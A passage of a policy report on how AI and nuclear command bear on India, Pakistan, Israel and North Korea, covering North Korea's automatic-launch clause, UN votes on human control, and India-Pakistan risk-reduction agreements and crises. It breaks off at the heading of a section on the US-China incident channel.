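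Neither text, as quoted, mentions a computer. "Automatically" could mean that sensors and software start the launch, or that officers have a standing order to fire without waiting for Kim. The delegation clause makes the standing order somewhat more likely, since an automated launch would not require a committee to receive the authority. Either reading is consistent with the view of Park Won-gon, a South Korean specialist whom Kwon quotes, that the arrangement could allow retaliation to proceed automatically if Kim were unable to decide.

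People or machines would also face the same problem of telling whether the command system had been attacked. A power cut, a cyberattack or a failed radio could cut off communications from Pyongyang just as a missile strike would. A ballistic missile would take little more than three minutes to fly the roughly 200 kilometres between Seoul and Pyongyang, by the formula used above, so officers who feared an attack on Kim would have almost no time to check.

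Bulin suggests that the constitutional changes were probably a response to American and Israeli actions earlier in 2026. In January, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In February, Israel, with American support, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and about 40 senior military officials. These events may explain why North Korea put delegation in its constitution in March, but they cannot explain the automatic clause, which is more than three years older.

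The size and readiness of North Korea's arsenal are uncertain. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, gives an estimate of 60 to 100 weapons and says the country could make enough material for 7 to 18 more each year. North Korea has also simulated nuclear strikes on South Korean air bases, ports and command posts. Han takes these exercises as a sign of advanced skill in commanding nuclear forces and authenticating orders, but outsiders see mainly what North Korean state media choose to show. Kristensen and Korda count no warheads as deployed. Missile tests continued in October 2026, and Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, reports that one test was meant to check an upgrade to a tactical ballistic missile.

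In March 2025 North Korean state media said that Kim Jong Un had watched a test of attack drones equipped with AI and had called unmanned weapons and AI a top priority in modernising the armed forces. He repeated this after another test that September. The reports did not explain what the AI did, and outsiders could not check whether it worked. None of the reports linked it to nuclear command.

North Korea has not promised that a person will make every nuclear decision. The 2022 law gives the decision to Kim in ordinary circumstances, but its automatic-launch clause applies when communications have failed and nobody is sure what happened, which is when a human check would be most useful.

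### The four compared

The entries on AI list the documented uses closest to nuclear forces, not confirmed uses in nuclear command.

| | India | Pakistan | Israel | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order nuclear use | Political Council chaired by the prime minister | National Command Authority chaired by the prime minister, with strong army influence | Not public; probably the prime minister with other ministers | Kim Jong Un, who may delegate to a command body |
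| Declared doctrine | No first use, with an exception for biological and chemical attack; massive retaliation | Rejects no first use; conditions deliberately vague | None; neither confirms nor denies having weapons | First use allowed in many situations; automatic strike if an attack endangers command |
| Readiness | Mostly stored apart, but canisters allow warheads to be fitted early | Probably stored apart in peacetime | Probably stored apart | Uncertain; regular simulated strikes |
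| Closest documented AI | Production of nuclear-capable missiles | Air force exercises and reconnaissance | Conventional targeting in Gaza | Attack drones, according to state media |
| Official words on human control of nuclear use | No specific promise | Endorsed the principle in 2024 | None | No general promise; Kim decides except under the automatic clause |

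## Why these four states are hard to bring into talks

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars India, Pakistan and Israel from full membership unless they disarm, but it doesn't forbid anyone to talk to them elsewhere. Treaty law explains less of the difficulty than it seems to. In December 2025, six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against a UN General Assembly resolution demanding human control over nuclear command, and four of those six were among the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Status, secrecy and rivalry explain much of the remaining difficulty.

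### What the treaty rules out

Because of the 1967 cutoff, any state that joins the NPT now has to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state. India would have to give up its roughly 190 warheads and open all its nuclear material to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Only South Africa has built nuclear weapons and then joined in this way. It dismantled six bombs and signed the treaty in 1991, when its government no longer saw much use for them. India, Pakistan and Israel still have rivals they want to deter.

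Members could in theory amend the treaty to move the cutoff date. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of the roughly 190 parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party with a seat on the IAEA's 35-member board at the time. Any one of these states could therefore block it.

The parties normally meet every five years to review the treaty. A state outside the treaty may attend as an observer, which lets it listen and circulate papers but not vote or block a decision. Israel attended as an observer in 2015. North Korea's status is unsettled because the parties have never agreed whether its 2003 withdrawal was valid. Chairs of the treaty's meetings have avoided ruling on the question by keeping North Korea's nameplate in their custody.

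The treaty also limits technical help. Its first article forbids the five recognized nuclear-weapon states from helping non-nuclear-weapon states, which by its definition include India and Pakistan, make nuclear weapons. After 2001 the United States paid for equipment and training to help Pakistan guard its arsenal. It reportedly held back permissive action links, the electronic locks on American weapons, partly because officials feared that sharing them would break the treaty. The same concern could arise if American engineers offered to test Pakistani warning software, though a hotline or a policy statement would not raise it.

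### The problem of rank

Many governments that gave up the option of nuclear weapons under the treaty fear that including India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea in talks alongside the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes would reward them for rejecting the treaty.

In October 2025, India and Pakistan both spoke in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, against a resolution urging them to join the NPT. India described itself as a responsible nuclear-weapon state and said this was not "a status for others to grant", according to an automatic transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). Pakistan called the treaty "inherently unequal and discriminatory" and said that the conclusions of its review conferences did not bind it.

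These objections reach well beyond the NPT. Suppose the five recognised powers agreed on rules for testing nuclear warning software and then invited India and Pakistan to sign. Indian officials might find every rule sensible and still refuse, because signing would mean accepting a text written without them. *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 India repeated at the UN that it wants disarmament through a universal, non-discriminatory framework, and said it was ready to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal arrangement. That is a large offer, but "multilateral" means that other states would share the obligations.

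A diplomatic text that treats the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty differently from the four outside it offends India and Pakistan, along with some states that have no nuclear weapons. Equatorial Guinea, for example, abstained on a Japanese disarmament resolution in 2025 partly because it thought the text implied that some nuclear weapons were legitimate and others were not. But treating all nine states alike alarms governments that do not want to reward proliferation.

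### Israel's silence and North Korea's condition

In the First Committee, Israel talks about Iran and regional security rather than its own nuclear weapons, because any promise about them would confirm that they exist. It argues that the NPT offers no remedy for the Middle East's problems, and that any regional framework needs the free consent of every state there. In 2025 the committee voted 145 to 6, with 29 abstentions, for an Arab-sponsored resolution on nuclear proliferation in the Middle East. Iran said the resolution urged Israel to join the treaty and admit inspectors, while Israel rejected it as one-sided.

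Israel cooperates on some nuclear matters despite its policy of opacity. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and sends data from its seismic stations to the treaty's data centre, according to its statement in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Countries without nuclear weapons do the same, so Israel can take part without admitting that it has any. Israel also endorsed an American-led declaration on military AI in 2023. An early version of that declaration included a commitment to human control over nuclear use, but the final version left it out.

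North Korea poses the opposite problem because it insists on talking as a nuclear-weapon state. It told the First Committee in 2025 that this status was permanent and that it had not built its weapons to win recognition. It also said that demands for complete denuclearisation interfered in its internal affairs. UN Security Council resolutions require it to give up the weapons, so governments that want to uphold those resolutions find it awkward to offer talks that leave disarmament aside.

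North Korea's position has not always been so rigid. Kim Jong Un met President Donald Trump in 2018 and 2019 with denuclearisation on the agenda, although the second meeting collapsed. In September 2025 Kim said he saw no reason to avoid talks with the Americans if they dropped their demand for denuclearisation. He might therefore accept talks about false alarms, which would not require North Korea to disarm, but nobody has tested this.

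### What a small arsenal gives away

Openness is riskier for a small nuclear power than for a large one. For example, a small power might have 20 mobile launchers and 60 shelters to hide them in. An attacker who can't tell which shelters are occupied has to aim at all 60. If an inspection report shows that 35 are empty, the attacker needs to aim at only 25.

Under New START, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia exchanged data on where their missiles were based, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. They could accept much more exposure than Pakistan can because an attacker already knew where their silos were. Their submarines at sea also stayed hidden whatever inspectors saw in port, while Pakistan has no such reserve at sea.

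Information about software could be just as sensitive. If a state with two warning radars disclosed that the same model interprets data from both, an enemy would learn that a single flaw in the model might make both radars useless at once. A large power with more sensors and more independent ways to send orders could disclose the same thing at less risk.

However, this argument justifies secrecy about locations and designs far better than silence about principles. A government can, without helping anyone find a launcher, say that only a person may order a launch. The United Kingdom keeps the size of its fairly small arsenal secret, yet it openly promises human control over nuclear use. Its submarines make that promise easier to give, but the promise doesn't reveal where they are.

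### Each state waits for a larger one

India plans against China as well as Pakistan, which makes it hard to design a deal between India and Pakistan that limits warhead numbers. Suppose the two agreed to stop at 200 warheads each. China has about 620. If its arsenal grew to 1,000, China would have five times as many warheads as India instead of roughly three times as many, and India would want to be free to respond. India could ask for an exemption for missiles meant for China, but Pakistan could not check where a missile was aimed.

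Bringing China into the talks would address this, but China has been reluctant to treat India as a nuclear equal. It has pointed to a 1998 resolution in which the Security Council told India and Pakistan to stop their nuclear programmes and denied them the status of nuclear-weapon states.

Statements in the First Committee in 2025 show that Pakistan, India, China and the United States each have a reason to wait for other states. Pakistan said it had shown its nuclear capability only after its neighbour brought such weapons to South Asia. India supported arms control negotiations among the states with the largest arsenals. China said those states should make deep cuts first so that the others could join later. The United States blamed China and Russia for refusing serious arms control.

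India's rivalry with China is mostly an obstacle to agreements with Pakistan that limit weapons. Warning Pakistan of a missile test doesn't weaken India against China. But some restrictions on AI would raise the same problem as warhead limits. India could hardly promise never to use AI to track Pakistani mobile missile launchers while keeping the same software for use against Chinese ones.

### Where the nine could meet

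The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have consulted one another since 2009 in what is usually called the P5 process, which by definition excludes the four. An agreement among the five on what human control requires would still cover nearly all the world's warheads, but they have made little progress. Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, complains in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the nuclear-weapon states have held no sustained discussions on how to put the principle of human control into practice. He calls for talks among the "major nuclear-armed states" and appeals to Trump and Xi in particular. His example of an attack on nuclear-related sites, which he fears AI will encourage, is India's 2025 strike on Pakistan, but the talks he emphasises would not include either country.

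Even the NPT's members could not agree on a final document at their review conference in New York in May 2026, so the conference produced no agreed text on AI in nuclear command. The four states had no vote there and cannot have caused the failure. Some states still want to use the review conferences to hold nuclear powers to account for progress towards eliminating nuclear weapons, as Zimbabwe argued in the First Committee in 2025. That would make the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states answer to the other parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel would have no obligation to do so.

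All nine nuclear-armed states belong to the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva that negotiates treaties. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban there, and supporters had to take the text to the General Assembly instead. The conference has not completed a treaty since.

Its longest deadlock concerns a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Pakistan objects that a ban covering only future production would lock in India's advantage in existing material. If one state had enough for 300 warheads and its rival had enough for 200, ending production would fix the gap at 100. Some countries without nuclear weapons, including Egypt and Cuba, also want a treaty to cover existing stocks. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a statement on behalf of France, the United Kingdom and the United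 States, criticizes two unnamed states for blocking these negotiations for decades. Pakistan has been open about its refusal. India says it supports negotiations, so two countries that both dislike the NPT can still take different positions on a particular measure.

The General Assembly also includes all nine nuclear-armed states, and it can act by majority vote. Its resolutions are not binding, but governments have to state a position when they vote on them. It also arranged a three-day exchange on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin see such exchanges as part of the subject's spread across international forums in 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, most of the discussion in Geneva concerned conventional operations, although many participants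 said that humans must make nuclear decisions.

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023. Each summit ends with a text that governments can choose to endorse. The text from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, included a clause on human control over nuclear use. Pakistan was the only one of the four states to endorse it. India and Israel did not, and neither North Korea nor Russia took part in the first two summits. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about 35 of some 85 governments endorsed the text. France and the United Kingdom did, but the United States and China did not, so REAIM has lost the support of two of the five nuclear-armed states inside the treaty.

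Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND) is an informal initiative that the United States started in 2019. Its working groups discuss what would have to change before states could disarm, and how to reduce nuclear risks in the meantime. India, Pakistan and Israel have taken part alongside members of the five, but North Korea has not. The three were probably willing to come because CEND makes no decisions and does not confer any status on participants. Su and colleagues think states could use both REAIM and CEND to exchange views and align principles on nuclear AI. CEND has the better attendance for this purpose, but any agreement reached there would have to be adopted elsewhere.

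### How the nine voted on AI in nuclear command

Mexico drafted the UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, after consultations that began in July. The resolution demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which such systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. It creates no new body and lets governments withhold information for national security reasons.

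The request to publish policies is addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", the NPT's term for the five nuclear-armed states it recognizes, so on a strict reading it does not apply to the other four. The general demand for human control applies to all states. The preamble notes the promises that China, the United States, France and the United Kingdom have already made and urges others to make similar ones.

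The United Nations reported that the Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents were nuclear-armed states, and the other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute, says all the nuclear-weapon states abstained or voted against the resolution. China therefore abstained, and so did Pakistan if the commentary includes states outside the NPT.

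The table also gives each state's position on the first two REAIM texts and on the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which Israel endorsed in 2023.

| State | 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command | REAIM text, 2023 | REAIM text, 2024 | US-led declaration, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
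| United Kingdom | Against | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| France | Against | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Russia | Against | No | No | No |
| China | Abstained | Endorsed | No | No |
| India | Abstained | No | No | No |
| Pakistan | Probably abstained | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |
| Israel | Against | No | No | Endorsed |
| North Korea | Against | No | No | No |

Treaty status is a poor predictor of these positions. Four of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty voted against the resolution, compared with two of the four nuclear-armed states outside it. Pakistan endorsed the first two REAIM texts, while Russia endorsed neither. Russia's record matches North Korea's on all four measures.

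The explanations of vote show how much the objections overlapped. France, the United Kingdom and the United States said the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the benefits of AI. In the same statement they repeated their commitment to human control over every action critical to nuclear use, so they rejected Mexico's text but accepted most of its central principle. The Trump administration thereby renewed a promise made by its predecessor.

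Russia called the resolution premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. It also thought that nuclear AI should be discussed mainly among states with nuclear weapons, along with other strategic stability issues. Russia's wording did not restrict such talks to the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes, but Russia did not propose inviting the other four.

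India's reasons for abstaining combined those of the Western three and Russia. It said that AI in nuclear command needed more discussion, that governments lacked a common understanding of key concepts, and that AI might improve these systems. It also said that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and repeated that principle at the UN in October 2026. Saalman met silence when she asked Indian diplomats about the subject, so these statements go further, but India has not explained how it applies the principle.

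Some non-nuclear governments shared these doubts. Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities, and Switzerland voted in favour but made a similar criticism. Egypt complained that Mexico had already made the text much less ambitious to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which still did not support it. Weaker wording alone is therefore unlikely to win the support of the nine nuclear-armed states.

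Votes on a second resolution, on military AI in general, suggest that political alignment matters too. In 2024 only North Korea and Russia opposed an earlier version in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In 2025 the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States, which had voted for the 2024 text, now feared a step towards centralised global control of the technology. Israel had neither opposed the 2024 text nor abstained. Its secrecy about nuclear weapons had not changed between the two votes, so its new position may instead reflect loyalty to Washington or an objection of its own.

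RSIS regards the nuclear resolution as a useful platform for further dialogue, and the resolution did put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), published by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, puts more weight on rivalry and on the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The vote supports the Foundation's reading, because it split the nine nuclear-armed states from most countries without nuclear weapons more sharply than it split the five nuclear-armed states inside the treaty from the four outside it.

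### The case for leaving the four out

Opponents of including the four states have a serious argument about incentives. A government that wants nuclear weapons has to weigh the benefits against sanctions and isolation. If it sees that others who defied the NPT eventually joined talks with the recognised nuclear powers, it may expect its own isolation to end too. Governments that kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons would get nothing for it, and South Korea and Japan, which are within range of North Korean missiles, would have particular reason to resent the four states' inclusion.

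This view has wide support on North Korea. In October 2026 the First Committee adopted a Japanese resolution by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). The resolution holds that North Korea cannot be recognised as a nuclear-armed state and calls on it to return to the NPT (UA.News, *UN Committee Supports Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution*, 2026). It covers many other subjects, so not every vote for it was a vote on North Korea, but a government that offered Pyongyang a seat among the nuclear powers would defy a large majority.

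There is also a practical case for smaller talks. Five states have 10 bilateral relationships among them, and nine have 36. If each state had an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting a given text, there would be a 59 per cent chance that all five accepted it, but only a 39 per cent chance that all nine did. The United States and Russia own about 86 per cent of the world's warheads and nearly all those on high alert, so they could do more than anyone else to reduce the danger of a launch on a false warning. Adding India and Pakistan would also bring in two governments that have blocked treaties in the Conference on Disarmament.

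The practical case is persuasive for limits on the largest arsenals. It does not justify India and Pakistan refusing to talk to each other, since those talks would involve only one relationship, or China refusing a discussion with India. Even a strong agreement between the United States and Russia could not remove the risk that a missile fired between Lahore and Delhi is misread.

The argument about incentives is harder to dismiss, but its strength depends on what the four states would receive. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their rule against supplying countries that do not accept full international inspections. That was a much bigger reward than a place in a discussion about warning software, yet no new state has tested a nuclear weapon since. One case can't prove that rewards are harmless, because governments tempted to follow India have also seen North Korea under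 sanctions and Iran under attack. But India's case does suggest that a meeting on false alarms would add little to the temptation, provided it gave no one a new legal status. Even such a meeting might be too much of a reward for North Korea, whose state media could present it as proof that the country's weapons had earned respect.

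## How admitting that escalation is possible can open talks

Two governments that want to avoid nuclear war can work together to prevent one without first agreeing on who may have nuclear weapons. Since 1988, India and Pakistan have signed several agreements to reduce the risk, although the NPT recognises neither as a nuclear-weapon state. They also went to war less than three months after signing one, so admitting the danger does not guarantee peace.

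### From fear to a narrow agreement

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither intends, limiting the damage if one starts, and spending less on preparing for it. They defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that serves these ends, so a telephone line counts as well as a cut in missiles. On this view, the two sides need not trust or like each other to cooperate.

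Suppose a false alarm frightens the leaders of two rival states. Each government has to conclude that a war could start without anyone choosing it, and then say so to the other. If both admit this fear, each learns that its rival would like to reduce the risk, which it could not learn by counting missiles. They can then agree on a narrow measure, such as a hotline that duty officers answer at all hours, without settling their other disputes.

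Learning about the other side's fear matters because a telephone line is useless if nobody answers. Suppose a line costs each government 1 unit to run and is worth 10 to each if both use it. If p is the chance that the other side will answer, running the line is worthwhile when 10p is more than 1, or p is above 10 per cent. A promise not to track the other side's missile launchers is riskier. If a government that keeps the promise gains 10 when the other side also keeps it and loses 30 when the other side does not, it should agree only if 10p − 30(1 − p) is above zero, or p is above 75 per cent. An admission that raised p from 5 to 30 per cent would justify the telephone line but not the promise about launchers. Admissions of shared danger should therefore lead to small measures much more often than to limits on weapons.

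Joseph Nye's article *Nuclear Learning and U.S.-Soviet Security Regimes* (1987) helps explain how governments come to see the danger. Nye distinguished simple learning from complex learning. In simple learning, leaders change their methods but keep the same goals, as when an air force rewrites its safety manual after an accident. In complex learning, they notice that their goals conflict and change their priorities, as when a leader decides that avoiding war matters more than winning a confrontation. Nye found that American and Soviet learning was uneven, and he recognised that policy can also change because different people come to power, so an agreement that follows a crisis is not enough to show that leaders learned from it.

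### Error, danger and status

A government might admit three different things, and the differences between them matter for talks with India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea:

- An admission of error concerns its own conduct, for example that its technicians fired a missile by mistake.
- An acknowledgement of shared danger is a statement that a nuclear war neither side wants could start between them.
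- Recognition of status means accepting the other state as a legitimate nuclear-weapon state.

Apologising for a stray missile has no bearing on anyone's right to nuclear weapons. Acknowledging a shared danger comes closer to addressing that right, since it usually means accepting that the other side has the weapons. But a government can accept that they exist without accepting a right to them, and governments often deal with situations they consider illegitimate. The United States has no diplomatic relations with North Korea, yet American officers in the United Nations Command, which has overseen the Korean armistice since 1953, have a telephone line to the North Korean army. North Korea stopped answering it in 2013 and started again in 2018, and the country's legal status was the same throughout.

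Diplomats can also write an agreement that keeps cooperation separate from recognition of a state's nuclear status. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom cooperate in territory that all three claim, because one article states that nothing done under the treaty strengthens or weakens any claim. A similar clause in an agreement on nuclear false alarms could protect every government's legal position. It could not stop a government from telling its own public that the agreement amounted to recognition, so a quiet meeting of military officers would be safer than a summit.

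### Washington and Moscow, 1963 and 1985

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials reportedly needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In a private letter to President John F. Kennedy, Khrushchev wrote that if war broke out, it would not be in their power to stop it. Kennedy wrote privately to Khrushchev, as the crisis ended, that "events could have become unmanageable". Eight months later their governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. President Lyndon Johnson used it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to explain that American aircraft taking off in the Mediterranean were going to help a damaged American ship, not to join the fighting.

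Before the crisis, the United States had already proposed communications between heads of government in a disarmament plan of April 1962 that was never adopted. Fear probably made the proposal urgent enough to become a separate agreement. The hotline does not help answer the status question, however, because Washington had recognised the Soviet government in 1933 and did not dispute its possession of nuclear weapons.

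In November 1985 President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev jointly stated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, traces these words to Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address, but he had already used them in a radio address in April 1982. In 1987 the two governments agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres and signed a treaty eliminating their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American officials used the centres on 11 September 2001 to reassure Russia that the heightened US alert was not aimed at it, according to *From declaration to feasibility*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations.

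Fear of an unwanted war contributed to this change. In November 1983, Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, alarmed some Soviet commanders. Reagan wrote in his diary that month that the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that someone ought to tell them none was planned. But Gorbachev also had strong economic reasons to reduce military spending, and the 1986 summit collapsed over American missile defence. The 1985 statement may have helped officials who already wanted agreements more than it persuaded those who did not.

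The same words have also been repeated with no visible effect. All five nuclear-weapon states repeated them on 3 January 2022 in the White House's *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (2022). Their leaders also said that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at any state and that they intended to avoid military confrontations. Russia invaded Ukraine about seven weeks later, and President Vladimir Putin then raised the alert level of his nuclear forces. The 2022 statement repeated a principle without attaching any new measure to it, whereas the two leaders in 1962 had written about a danger they were facing that week.

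### India and Pakistan, 1986 to 2007

In the winter of 1986–87, India held Brasstacks, a very large military exercise close to the Pakistani border. Pakistan could not tell whether the exercise was cover for an invasion and moved armoured forces to where they could attack India. India then sent more troops to the border. The two governments agreed in February 1987 to start pulling back, and on 31 December 1988 they signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of the facilities' latitudes and longitudes every January since 1992, including in January 2026, less than eight months after they fired missiles at each other.

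The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities is the clearest case of two governments acknowledging a danger without settling either's nuclear status. Neither said at the time that it had nuclear weapons. India called its 1974 test peaceful, and Pakistan had not tested. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment plants and other places that hold nuclear material, whatever the material is for. Israel could in principle accept similar language without confirming that it has a bomb, but it might not want to, since it has bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria and nuclear sites in Iran.

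Brasstacks only partly explains the agreement. Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, and India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, had agreed on the idea orally in December 1985, a year before the crisis. Pakistan feared at the time that India would copy Israel's 1981 attack on the Iraqi reactor. The signing had to wait until Benazir Bhutto became Pakistan's prime minister and Gandhi travelled to Islamabad for a regional summit.

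| Date | Subject | Main promises | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1988 | Nuclear facilities | Not to attack them, and to exchange a list every January | Command centres that hold no nuclear material |
| February 1999 | Lahore memorandum | To discuss doctrine, guard against accidental or unauthorised use, report dangerous incidents and give notice of ballistic missile tests | Details left for later talks |
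| October 2005 | Ballistic missile tests | To give at least three days' notice | Cruise missiles |
| February 2007 | Accidents with nuclear weapons | To report at once any accident that could spread fallout across the border or start a nuclear war | Accidents with conventional weapons |

Two 1991 agreements, on giving notice of military exercises and on keeping combat aircraft away from the border, dealt with the kind of misunderstanding that Brasstacks had caused. The 2007 agreement was to last five years, and the governments extended it in 2012 and 2017. It is less clear whether they renewed it in 2022.

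The Lahore memorandum followed the nuclear tests of May 1998. Eight months after the Security Council's resolution against the tests, India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled by bus to Lahore to meet Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif. They declared that the nuclear dimension of their security added to their responsibility to avoid conflict. Neither needed the Security Council's approval to say this. Both countries were under sanctions for the tests, so they also wanted to look responsible.

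### Kargil

While the prime ministers met in Lahore, Pakistan's army was already carrying out a plan to occupy mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India discovered the intruders in early May 1999. The war that followed lasted until July and killed more than 500 Indian soldiers and a disputed number of Pakistanis. Sharif later said the army had not told him about the plan, but the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, said it had.

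If Sharif was telling the truth, he did not control the people who could create the danger he acknowledged. An acknowledgement from Pakistan would then mean little unless its generals agreed with it. The same problem could arise with the other three states, because the officials who usually attend diplomatic meetings may have no influence over nuclear forces.

A more troubling explanation is that the planners understood the danger and exploited it, expecting fear of nuclear war to stop India from widening the fighting. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox, in which a nuclear stalemate can make smaller attacks seem safer. India did keep its aircraft on its own side of the line. Khan thinks the paradox grows stronger as AI makes the battlefield easier to watch and shortens reaction times. If she is right, two governments could fight more often even if they fully agree that nuclear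 war would be a disaster.

The Lahore memorandum still had some value, because the 2005 and 2007 agreements turned two of its promises into detailed rules. These agreements followed another long military standoff in 2001–02 and a ceasefire in November 2003. Officials signed the 2007 agreement days after bombs killed 68 people on a train from Delhi towards Pakistan. By then, the two governments cared enough about the talks' success to continue them despite the attack.

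### The missile of March 2022

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that landed about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It was apparently unarmed, and nobody died. Pakistan made the incident public the next day. On 11 March, India's defence ministry attributed the accidental firing to a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the incident deeply regrettable. That August, India dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedure.

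India admitted an error but did not say that the missile could have started a war. Pakistan complained that India had not warned it immediately and asked for a joint investigation, which India refused. The 2005 agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles and the 2007 agreement covers nuclear weapons, so neither clearly obliged India to report a stray conventional cruise missile. The two governments could have covered such accidents in a one-page agreement, but they did not. India punished officers and tightened procedures, which seems to be what Nye calls simple learning.

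Pakistan had already gone two days without retaliating when India explained what had happened, so the admission does not account for that initial restraint. It may have made it easier for Pakistan to leave the matter there.

### After May 2025

The May 2025 conflict gave both governments a much stronger reason to talk. After the ceasefire, both armies soon began withdrawing the extra troops they had sent to the border. Neither government appears to have announced a new nuclear agreement since. Ten months after the conflict, Khan acknowledged that regional politics made new safeguards seem impossible.

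The most senior officers of Pakistan and India drew different lessons about the risk of escalation. At the end of May 2025, General Sahir Shamshad Mirza of Pakistan told Reuters that the next crisis could be more dangerous, because nobody can "rule out any strategic miscalculation at any time". General Anil Chauhan of India said that there was "a lot of space" before the nuclear threshold. Each view suited the officer's own side. Pakistan gains if outsiders worry about escalation, while India gains if it can punish Pakistan with conventional strikes without alarming them.

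The earlier agreements also came when relations were improving. India and Pakistan had downgraded their diplomatic relations in 2019, and in April 2025 India suspended the treaty for sharing the rivers of the Indus basin. A crisis may give leaders something to agree on, but the record suggests that they sign only when they also want better relations for other reasons. These few cases are too varied to prove that, and other crises may have produced private understandings that outsiders never heard about.

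### Why a leader might refuse to admit it

A government can exaggerate its fear to make a rival back down, which is what Indian leaders mean by nuclear blackmail. Schelling explained how a leader could profit from a risk of war that he did not fully control. The best way to tell an acknowledgement from a threat is to look at what the speaker offers. A government that says "A war could start, so stop your operation" asks only its rival to act, while one that says "A war could start, so let us both report stray missiles within ten minutes" also commits itself. The test is imperfect, because a weaker state might propose a ban on weapons held mostly by its rival, and it is harder to apply during a battle than in a calm period.

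India has a more specific worry about outside mediation. Since signing an agreement with Pakistan in 1972, it has insisted that the two countries settle their disputes between themselves, while Pakistan has often welcomed outside help. After the 2025 ceasefire, President Donald Trump claimed credit for it and offered to help with Kashmir, and India denied that he had mediated. If an Indian prime minister said publicly that nuclear war was possible, other governments might use the statement to justify intervening in Kashmir. But the United States became involved in 1999, 2019 and 2025 without any such statement from India. India and Pakistan signed all four agreements in the table as bilateral deals, and they could discuss a fifth privately. A reliable channel between them would also give other governments less reason to intervene.

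Leaders may also fear that admitting the risk will make them look weak. Kennedy kept a naval blockade around Cuba while he wrote to Khrushchev, and Reagan was expanding American forces when he said that nuclear war could not be won, so neither admission looked like surrender. But Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, partly because of his handling of Cuba. A leader with rivals at home would probably be safer making the admission in private, or jointly with the other side so that neither has to go first.

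### AI as a subject for talks in 2026

AI may be one of the easier nuclear subjects to discuss. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that concern about AI has already produced modest cooperation on nuclear risks while traditional arms control has stalled. Governments can promise human control without revealing secrets, and because the technology is new, they can discuss what might go wrong without admitting to an accident.

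Perry World House notes two obstacles to an agreement: states like to keep their options open while a technology is new, and rapid change could make an agreement obsolete. The researchers reply that what matters is how fast militaries adopt AI, and that they adopt it much more slowly than companies improve it. That is probably true of nuclear command, where equipment lasts for decades, but it is less convincing for commercial language models, which staff officers can start using within days.

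### The US–China incident channel

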